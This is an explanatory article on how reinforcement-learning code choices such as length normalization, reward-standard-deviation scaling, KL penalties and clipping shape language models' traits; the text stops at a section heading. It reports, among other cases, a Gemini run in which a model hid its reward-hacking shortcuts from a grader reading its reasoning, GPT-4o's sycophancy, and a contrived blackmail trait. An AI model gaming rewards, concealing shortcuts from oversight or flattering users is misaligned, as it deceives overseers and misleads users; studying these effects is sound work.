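# How implementation details in reinforcement learning shape a language model's personality traits

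## How reinforcement learning turns scored answers into habits

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a large amount of existing writing. Most then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a checker or a second model scores them, and training code adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

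This later stage affects how long a model's answers are, how confident they sound and how much they vary, as well as how accurate they are. A scorer that gives long answers higher marks will produce a long-winded model, but the code that uses the scores to update the model also involves choices that the scores don't determine, such as what to divide a sum by or how to treat an answer cut off at the length limit. Some of these implementation details change the style of a model's answers even when the scoring stays the same. For example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth in answer length during reasoning training to a single division.

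### From a predicted token to an update

One arithmetic question, "What is 17 × 6?", is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The policy is the model itself, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. After the text "17 × 6 =", a policy might give "102" a probability of 0.5, "112" a probability of 0.2, and other tokens the rest. A response is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including any reasoning, such as "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 102." The reward is the response's score. Liu and colleagues used a very simple rule, 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so this response earns 1. For qualities that can't be checked this way, such as the tone of a letter, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its score as the reward.

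A reward of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing the policy's usual reward. The baseline estimates that usual reward, say 0.5 for a policy that gets this product right half the time. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, which here is 0.5 for a right response and −0.5 for a wrong one.

The code then computes the loss, a number that training tries to reduce. In the simplest version, the loss for a token is minus its advantage times the logarithm of its probability. For "102", with probability 0.5 and advantage 0.5, the loss is about 0.35; if the probability rose to 0.6, the loss would fall to about 0.26. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters, or internal numbers, changed slightly. If slightly raising a parameter would make "102" more likely, the update raises it.

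Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of this gradient, written for a quantity to push up instead of down:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled tokens, $a_n$ is one of them, $s_n$ is the text before it, $A_n$ is its estimated advantage, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

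Subtracting a baseline may look like tampering with the score, but it leaves the average update as it was. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, rely on a short piece of algebra to show why. Take the push on each possible next token and weight it by that token's probability. The pushes add up to the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1 and so never changes:

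$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the score can reduce the noise in the update without changing the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the chosen token. The baseline multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability, which averages to zero over the tokens the model might sample, so the baseline's contribution also averages to zero.

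The average direction of a biased gradient differs from that of the objective the developer wrote down, and sampling more responses does not correct the error. Bias can come from ordinary engineering as well as from a formula. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual for the open-source training library TRL, describes how developers often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another to save time. The two programs handle numerical precision differently, so the responses come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained.

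### PPO and GRPO

Schulman and colleagues, at OpenAI, devised proximal policy optimization (PPO) for simulated robots and Atari games. Making several updates from the same batch saves time collecting samples, but they found that with the plain gradient this often leads to "destructively large policy updates". PPO therefore compares each action's current probability with its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once that ratio moves past a set limit in the favoured direction, the code ignores any further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, PPO with a limit of 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method with no limit did worse than acting at random, averaging −0.39.

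PPO commonly gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come at each point. For language models, this network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid needing a value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

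That average includes the response being judged, which technically breaks the condition on baselines given above. This does little harm because, as Liu and colleagues point out, subtracting the group average gives the same result as subtracting the average of the other responses, up to a constant factor. For a group of four, the result is three quarters as large.

### The GRPO objective and its five parts

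In slightly condensed notation, *DeepSeekMath* defines the quantity to maximize as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{|o_i|}\right]$$

$$S_i=\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big\}$$

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

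Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The $i$-th response, $o_i$, has $|o_i|$ tokens and reward $r_i$, and $S_i$ is the sum of its tokens' terms. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The loss is the negative of the objective. Five parts of the procedure matter for what follows.

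1. **Division by response length**, $1/|o_i|$, also called length normalization. It turns the sum over a response's tokens into an average, so that a long response does not outweigh a short one merely by having more tokens.
2. **Division by the group's standard deviation**, the $\mathrm{std}$ under the advantage. It removes the scale of the rewards, so that a scorer marking out of 100 and a scorer marking out of 1 produce updates of the same size.
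3. **The KL penalty**, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. It makes the policy pay for differing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen earlier copy, because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from.
4. **The clip**, inherited from PPO, with its limit $\varepsilon$. It restrains how far the policy can move on the strength of one batch.
5. **The maximum length.** It has no symbol in the formula, but it caps $|o_i|$: a response ends when the policy produces a stop token or when the token budget runs out, which keeps the cost of sampling within bounds.

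The origin of the length division is uncertain. Liu and colleagues found it in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's own formula does not contain it. They guess that programmers carried it over from the code for pretraining, the first stage of training, where every stretch of text has the same length and dividing by that length does no harm. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the divisor varies too.

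Not every part has an effect in every run. *DeepSeekMath* updated the policy once per batch of samples, so the policy being updated was still the one that had written the responses. All the ratios therefore equaled 1, and the clip had no effect. The clip matters when developers split a batch into several updates, as they often do to save time.

### One group of four

Suppose the policy answers "What is 17 × 6?" four times, and the checker awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

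| Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "102." | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| "I think it's 102. Let me check: 60 + 42 = 102." | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| "Easy: 112." | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "17 × 6 = 96." | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 above or below the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. These values depend on how the code computes the standard deviation. Shen and colleagues' definition divides by the group size, four, but statistical software often divides by one less, which would give advantages of about +0.87 and −0.87. If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing about the question from the group.

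When GRPO scores only the finished response, it applies a single advantage to every token. In the second response, "I think" and "Let me check" receive the same +1 as "102". In the third, "Easy" receives the same −1 as "112". The checker scored only the final number, but the update also affects the hedge, the show of checking and the breezy opening. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method called self-distillation, says it is very hard to credit or blame particular tokens when the whole response has one value. PPO tries to address this by using a value model to estimate a value for each token.

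Not every phrase in a right answer becomes a habit. If opening with "Easy" makes no difference to whether the policy gets a problem right, then over many groups the word will appear at the same rate in right and wrong responses. Its pushes will cancel, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. A phrase that helps, as "Let me check" may when the policy goes on to check, gets a steady positive push. Because the same parameters serve every prompt, the phrase can also become more likely on questions where there is nothing to check.

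The cancelling has limits, however. A training run is finite, so chance imbalances in the samples can affect the model. More important for implementation details, the cancelling depends on an unbiased gradient. If the code weights a response by something other than its advantage, such as its length, training can make a phrase that lengthens responses steadily more or less likely, even when the phrase has no bearing on correctness. The model can then develop a trait that nobody intended.

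### Variety and confidence

Two measured quantities come up repeatedly in work on such traits. Entropy expresses how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

If a policy gives "So", "Thus" and "Therefore" each a one-third probability of starting a sentence, its entropy at that point is about 1.10 (using natural logarithms). If it gives "So" 98 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.11, and nearly every such sentence will begin with "So". Low entropy is fine when only one token is correct, but across whole responses it makes them alike. It also slows learning, because a policy that keeps producing the same response never tries others that might score better. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms", the paper in which Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, includes an optional entropy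 bonus to keep the policy exploring.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that states 90 percent confidence in each of a hundred answers is well calibrated on those questions if 90 answers are correct, and overconfident if only 70 are. The 1-or-0 reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so "certainly 102" and "probably 102" both earn 1, while "certainly 112" and "probably 112" both earn 0. The model's stated confidence may still change during training, even though a developer who uses this reward has expressed no preference about it.

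### What "optimizer" means, and which versions are in use

The word "optimizer" has a narrow and a broad sense. The settings table of *ReCo* (2026), a proposed change to how GRPO weights responses, lists the optimizer as "AdamW". AdamW is an update rule that computes how far to move each parameter from a finished gradient, using running averages of earlier gradients. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) uses the word for the machinery that estimates advantages and limits how far the policy may move. From here on, "optimizer" means the whole procedure from score to update, of which AdamW is one part. For example, *MechVQA* (2026), a study of models that read mechanical drawings, compares three reinforcement learning algorithms, which count as different optimizers in this sense even though all three use AdamW with the same learning rate.

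Those three algorithms, GRPO and two of its descendants, are a fair sample of published practice in 2026. PPO also remains in use. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls GRPO widely adopted and describes DAPO, which drops the KL penalty, lets probabilities rise further than they can fall before they are clipped, and averages the loss over tokens instead of responses. DAPO comes from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026). GSPO computes one probability ratio per response, while GRPO computes one per token. Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Newer variants include SAPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, which gradually reduces a token's influence instead of cutting it off with a clip.

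Numerical settings differ as widely as the formulas. The values for DAPO and for DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 reasoning model that made GRPO famous, come from Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of published recipes for TRL users. *Frontier Learning* (2026) is about choosing training problems.

| Recipe | Weight of KL penalty (β) | Clip limit (ε) | Maximum response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
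| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | 10 | 32,768 |
| DAPO | 0 | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | 20,480 |
| *ReCo* | 0.001 | 0.2 | 2,048 or 3,072 |
| *Frontier Learning* | 0; 0.0001 in long runs | 0.2; 0.28 up in long runs | 2,048 or 4,096 |

A clip limit of 10 is very loose. It lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before the clip acts, and its lower bound of −9 never takes effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. For comparison, *DeepSeekMath* had used a KL weight of 0.04 and a maximum of 1,024 tokens.

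Training runs described as GRPO therefore no longer all use the same formula. By default, Hugging Face's GRPO trainer neither divides by each response's own length nor applies the KL penalty. Unsloth, another training library, uses DAPO's averaging by default, and its *Advanced RL Documentation* marks the original length division as not recommended. By default, Unsloth also counts responses that hit the maximum length when computing the loss. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and engineering problems, was trained with a version of GRPO that excluded such responses, dropped the division by standard deviation, raised the upper clip limit and removed the KL penalty.

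Developers have had different reasons for removing the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Liu and colleagues argue that a checker of correct answers, unlike a reward model, stays reliable as the policy drifts, so the penalty is no longer needed. The *Aryabhata 2* team removed it because they could not fit both the policy and the reference model in the memory of their two graphics processors.

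## What makes a trait an effect of the training code and not of the reward

A language model can come out of reinforcement learning wordier, more flattering or more sure of itself for several reasons. The reward or the training prompts may have encouraged the trait, the starting model may already have had it, or it may have arisen by chance in one run. The training code is another possible cause, and showing that it is responsible requires exact definitions and a controlled comparison.

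### Traits and how they move

A trait is a tendency in how a model answers that persists across prompts and that someone can count or score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, turn this idea into a quantity that a computer can estimate. They start with a scoring function $s(x,a)$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $a$ and returns a number. It might return 1 if the response contains "Let me check" and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level at training step $t$ is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi_t$ gives:

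$$T_t=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x,a)\big]$$

The prompts come from a held-out set, which training never used. A phrase that appears only on problems the model was trained on is not a trait in this sense.

Soubki and colleagues then work out how one update changes the trait level:

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t,s),\qquad \omega_t(x,a)=\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid x)}{\pi_t(a\mid x)}$$

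The ratio $\omega_t$ is a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait level is the covariance between that ratio and the trait score, so a trait rises when the responses that show it gain probability. Suppose 40 percent of a policy's responses to each prompt contain "Let me check", and an update makes each of those responses 10 percent more likely. The other responses must become about 7 percent less likely for the probabilities still to add up to 1. The trait level rises by 0.04, from 0.40 to 0.44, which equals the covariance.

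Biologists call this the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population's average for a characteristic. The short form above holds for traits that depend only on the text. For a trait measured inside the network, such as the activity of an internal feature, the equation needs a second term, because the same text can produce different activity after an update.

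The reward affects the equation through $\omega_t$, which also depends on the length divisor, the clip and the size of each step. Two versions of the code can therefore give every response the same reward and still change a trait by different amounts. The equation measures how strongly an update selected for a trait, but not what caused the selection. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework that addresses this by describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common.

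### What counts as an implementation detail

An implementation detail is a choice in the training code about how to turn scores into updates, without changing the intended reward or the data. Examples include dividing by response length and setting the clip limit. Some of these details have large effects.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, covers algorithms separately from loss aggregation, the rule for combining many tokens' terms into one loss, which it puts under "Implementation". That split suits a reader who wants to learn the formulas before the programming. For finding the cause of a trait, it matters more whether a choice acts before or after the scorer assigns a reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is part of GRPO's published formula, but it counts as an implementation detail here because it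 acts on rewards that already exist.

### Traits that the reward never scored

The reward can change a trait it doesn't score, so a trait's absence from the reward doesn't show that the training code produced it. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for traits that rise or fall because they happen to accompany something the reward does score.

The researchers began with a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined how likely each answer was to earn a reward. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with high or low quality but played no part in the reward. With the same reward rule and code throughout, the trait became more common over 2,000 GRPO updates when it was correlated with high quality, and less common when it was correlated with low quality.

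They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Most versions of the training prompts included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The researchers varied how often the hint was right across versions, from 10 to 90 percent, and trained the model three times on each version, with a different random seed each time. To measure sycophancy, here meaning a tendency to adopt the user's suggestion, they asked the trained models 512 held-out questions, once with each of two different wrong hints, and checked whether the answer changed to match the hint.

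| How often training hints were right | Seeds that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The pattern makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so following a hint beats guessing only when hints are right more often than that. The model trained without hints answered 99 percent of the unhinted questions correctly, so it was able to learn the task. The sycophantic models differed from the others partly because of the prompts, which were the only thing the researchers deliberately varied, and partly because of luck.

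### Changing one line

A developer can test whether a line of training code causes a trait by training two sets of models that differ only in that line, with the same starting model, prompts, reward and other settings. The developer trains each version with several random seeds and measures the trait on held-out prompts. If the trait differs clearly more between the two versions than between seeds of the same version, the line caused the difference, at least for that model and task.

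Holding the starting model fixed matters because much of a model's character may form before reinforcement learning. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining together with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The team does not extend the finding to other companies' models. Still, it makes comparing two finished products a poor way to learn what their reinforcement learning code did.

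The prompts have to match for the reason the hint experiment illustrates. The responses can't match beyond the start of training, because after one update the two versions sample from different policies. The test is still valid. If a line of code makes responses slightly longer, and the longer responses then shape later updates, the accumulated difference is part of that line's effect.

Testing whether a code change affects a trait takes several seeds, because identical code can produce models with different traits. At 75 percent hint accuracy, two of the three seeds turned sycophantic under the same code. If the true rate is two thirds, a developer who trained one model with the old code and one with the new would find that only one was sycophantic four times in nine, even if the change had no effect. With three seeds per version, a clean split, with all three models sycophantic on one side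 and none on the other, would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Soubki and colleagues also gave each numbered seed the same underlying arithmetic problems in every version, which removes one source of noise.

Some changes to the training code only speed up learning. If more accurate models write longer answers, a version that learns faster will be wordier after 100 updates, even if the change has no separate effect on length. Comparing versions at equal accuracy, as well as after equal numbers of updates, helps to show whether a change affected the model's style or only how fast it learned.

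The answer also depends on what replaces the line. In a parallel case involving training data, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Gemini had picked up from a teacher model whose answers were used as fine-tuning examples, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed both traits, while deleting those prompts did not. Anyone who had tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that those prompts played no part. Similarly, a developer who stops dividing by each response's length can divide by a constant instead, or by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so "the effect of length division" means the difference between dividing by length and using one of these alternatives.

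### Goblins and flattery

Companies rarely publish such tests of their products, but OpenAI has described two unwanted habits in enough detail to classify.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. When it jumped again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

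OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions as in samples with them. Outputs with the words were also included in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with a Nerdy option.

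This was a reward effect. The scores favoured the words, so any code that makes high-scoring responses more likely would have made the words more common. Their spread to ordinary conversations fits that explanation, since the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. But OpenAI reports only scores and usage counts, not a pair of runs that differed only in the Nerdy reward, so we don't know how much of the habit came from that reward and how much came from the recycled examples.

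A more serious case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

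Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering one scores higher when the two signals are added, by 1.1 to 0.9. The weight on each signal may be a single number in a settings file, but changing it changes the score that a response receives, so the weight is part of the reward.

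OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The case shows a weakness in testing changes one at a time, since each change had looked beneficial on its own. If a trait appears only when two changes are combined, adding either one to the old version will not produce it, but removing either one from the new version will eliminate it. A developer looking for the cause of a trait should therefore start with the version that has it and remove changes one at a time. The developer also has to measure the trait, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test at the time.

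### When a mistake in the code changes the score

Unlike those two cases, a training run that Google described in October 2026 began with a programming error, and it makes the effects of the training code harder to separate from those of the reward. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, write that a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

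Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, the model became less open about its shortcuts but did not take fewer. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's writing, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

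A developer can check whether a code change acts through the reward by scoring the same saved batch of responses with both versions of the code. If the scores differ, the change acts through the reward. If the scores agree but the updates computed from them differ, the change is an implementation detail. Under Google's faulty set-up, a response whose reasoning discussed a shortcut could lose marks that it would have kept if the grader had seen only the solution, so this is a reward effect, even though nobody intended it. On a literal reading of the definition, the slip might pass for an implementation detail, because the developers' intentions for the reward had not changed. But an implementation detail has to leave unchanged both the reward that the developer wanted and the reward that the responses actually receive.

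The choice of which tokens receive the advantage belongs to the training code, not the reward. Even when the grader sees only the solution, the code can apply the resulting advantage to the reasoning tokens as well, as GRPO does, or only to the solution's tokens. This choice changes the updates but leaves every score the same. In Google's comparison, hacking-related words stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning. This suggests that the score caused the decline in those words when the grader could see the reasoning, although the comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind.

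Applied to other choices, the check gives these results.

| Choice in the code | Do the scores of saved responses change? | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on users' thumbs-up ratings | Yes | Reward |
| Letting the grader read the reasoning | Yes | Reward |
| Scoring a cut-off answer as wrong | Yes, for cut-off answers | Reward |
| Leaving cut-off answers out of the loss | No | Implementation |
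| Dividing by response length | No | Implementation |
| Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards | No | Implementation |
| How the code estimates the KL penalty | No | Implementation |

The effects of how cut-off answers are scored are the easiest to misclassify. A programmer may regard the scoring rule as an implementation detail, but if a checker returns 0 whenever it finds no final answer, a sound argument that is cut off before its conclusion gets the same score as a mistake, and the reward then partly measures length.

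Here, "reward" means only the score from the checker or reward model, before any KL penalty. Some training code subtracts the penalty from each response's score, while GRPO puts it in the loss. If "reward" included the penalty, the same trait could be attributed to the reward in one program and to the training code in another, even though both programs optimize the same objective.

### Where to look for a cause

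A change in how the training code weights a response can often be rewritten as a change in the response's reward. For example, dividing a response's contribution by its length has the same effect on a single update as dividing its advantage by that length. The distinction still helps a developer decide what to inspect when looking for the source of a habit, because effects of the code and effects of the reward leave evidence in different places.

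OpenAI found the goblins' source by comparing the scores of outputs with and without the words. The same audit would have missed the length division that Liu and colleagues identified, because their checker scored only correctness. A developer who saw no preference for length in the scores might have concluded that the problems required long answers. A developer could also mistake an effect of the reward for an effect of the training code, but removing the length division would not have stopped a reward that favoured goblins.

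Some traits depend on both the reward and the training code. Suppose four playful answers score 0.70, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72, and the two with the higher score mention a goblin. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.71, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.01, so the answers get advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as if two had been wrong and two right. Correcting the scorer's slight preference would remove the push toward goblins. Removing the division from the code would leave a push one hundredth the size, which other differences between the answers might easily outweigh. A researcher who tested each change separately would correctly conclude that both the reward and the code are causes.

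## Dividing by answer length, and longer wrong answers

Dividing a response's loss by its length changes how strongly training rewards or punishes each token, so a model can learn to be brief when it is right and long-winded when it is wrong, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

### How the division treats short and long answers

Suppose a policy answers one question four times. Two answers are right, one 100 tokens long and the other 400. The other two are wrong and have the same two lengths. GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The code then divides each advantage by the length of the answer.

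| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |

Each token of the short right answer gets four times as strong a push upward as each token of the long right answer. Each token of the short wrong answer likewise gets a stronger push downward than each token of the long wrong answer.

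The extra tokens might seem to make up for this, since 400 pushes of 0.0025 add up to the same total as 100 pushes of 0.01. But training makes a response more common by raising the probability of the whole response, and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Leaving out the clip and the KL penalty, response $o_i$ to question $q$ therefore contributes this much to the update:

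$$\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})=\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

The checker gave the short and long right answers the same score, but the policy learns as if the short one had earned 0.01 and the long one 0.0025. Without the division by length, every right answer in the example would count as +1 and every wrong one as −1.

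Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that dividing by answer length makes a model drift toward shorter answers if it gets most of its training problems right, and toward longer ones if it gets most of them wrong.

GRPO's baseline weakens that dependence, at least at first. Suppose the policy gets two of eight answers right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are short. The advantages are about +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. The one short right answer gets a weight of about +0.0173 per token, and the three short wrong answers get about −0.0058 each, so the weights on short answers add up to zero. The weights on long answers cancel too. Right answers still get shorter and wrong answers longer, but the average length does not change if each answer's probability moves in proportion to its weight.

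This balance is unlikely to last through a long training run. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model usually needs to write out some reasoning to get a hard problem right, so its right answers can shrink only so far. Its wrong answers can keep growing until they reach the maximum length. Once the right answers stop shrinking, the average length depends on how many answers are wrong.

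### Why longer answers looked like better reasoning

In 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. As training went on, R1-Zero's accuracy rose and its answers grew steadily longer. In some answers the model broke off to correct itself, which became known as an "aha moment".

Many researchers took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Hard problems take more steps to solve, and the reward did not score length, so it was reasonable to suppose that answers grew because longer reasoning succeeded more often. Other groups then saw the same growth with different algorithms and code, which made it look like a general consequence of this kind of training.

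Liu and colleagues proposed that the length division caused part of the growth. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They trained one version with ordinary GRPO and another with Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Both versions had the same 1-or-0 reward.

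Answers grew longer under both versions while the reward was rising. When the gains in reward slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five sets of mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was no lower.

The divisions don't explain the early growth, since it also happened without them. Longer working may have helped the model at that stage. The later growth is more suspicious, because it brought little further reward and Dr. GRPO largely prevented it.

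The team repeated the comparison on a model based on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Llama models are weaker at mathematics than Qwen models of similar size, and the team was studying whether extra mathematical pretraining would help them benefit from reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, the pattern that had made R1-Zero famous. Much of the growth in length went away with Dr. GRPO, but someone who had run only GRPO could have concluded that mathematical pretraining had enabled Llama to develop long reasoning.

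### The same division in PPO code

The other groups' results were less independent than they seemed. Liu and colleagues found the length division in five PPO programs: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The last two were attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. Their developers saw answers grow even though they used PPO, whose formula has no length bias. However, their code contained the same division as GRPO.

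The mismatch between the code and the formula is easy to miss because taking a mean is so common in machine learning. A typical implementation calls a function named `masked_mean`, which adds up the loss over the response's tokens and divides by the number of those tokens. PPO code with this division was in circulation before DeepSeek published GRPO, which includes the division in its formula.

Liu and colleagues guess that the habit came from pretraining, where averaging keeps the numbers in a manageable range. When every block of text has 4,096 tokens, the division scales every update equally, and a developer can undo the effect by adjusting the learning rate. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines the length of each response and therefore the divisor.

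Their fix replaces the token count with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. With a constant of 3,000, each token in the four-answer example would have a weight of about 0.00033, positive or negative, regardless of the answer's length. Other replacements have their own effects on length.

An experiment with PPO gives an idea of how far dividing by answer length can stretch answers when a model never succeeds. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, on just four olympiad problems. They chose problems that the model failed even after many attempts, so every answer earned the same reward of −0.5. The answers grew longer during training, which can't have been a response to success, and the loss fell as they grew.

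Their explanation turns on how PPO assigns credit. A setting called λ controls how far the final reward spreads back over earlier tokens. At the usual value of 0.95, and if the value model's predictions change little along the way, the advantages in a long response add up to about

$$R\,(1+0.95+0.95^2+\dots)\approx\frac{R}{1-0.95}=20R$$

Here $R$ is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. This sum does not depend on length, but averaging it over $T$ tokens gives a loss of about $-20R/T$. For a wrong answer with $R=-1$, the loss is 0.02 at 1,000 tokens and 0.002 at 10,000. The policy can therefore reduce its loss on a wrong answer by making the answer longer.

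In the calculation by Fatemi and colleagues, length enters only through the division by $T$, which is in the five programs but not in the published objective. They treat this averaging as part of PPO and attribute the growth to reinforcement learning itself, but their PPO result is better evidence that the division causes the growth than they acknowledge.

GRPO would not behave this way on the same problems, because when every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and dividing them by length changes nothing. The team also tried GRPO on four unsolvable problems, and the answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. They think this was probably because short answers incur a smaller KL penalty.

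### How much of the growth the division explains

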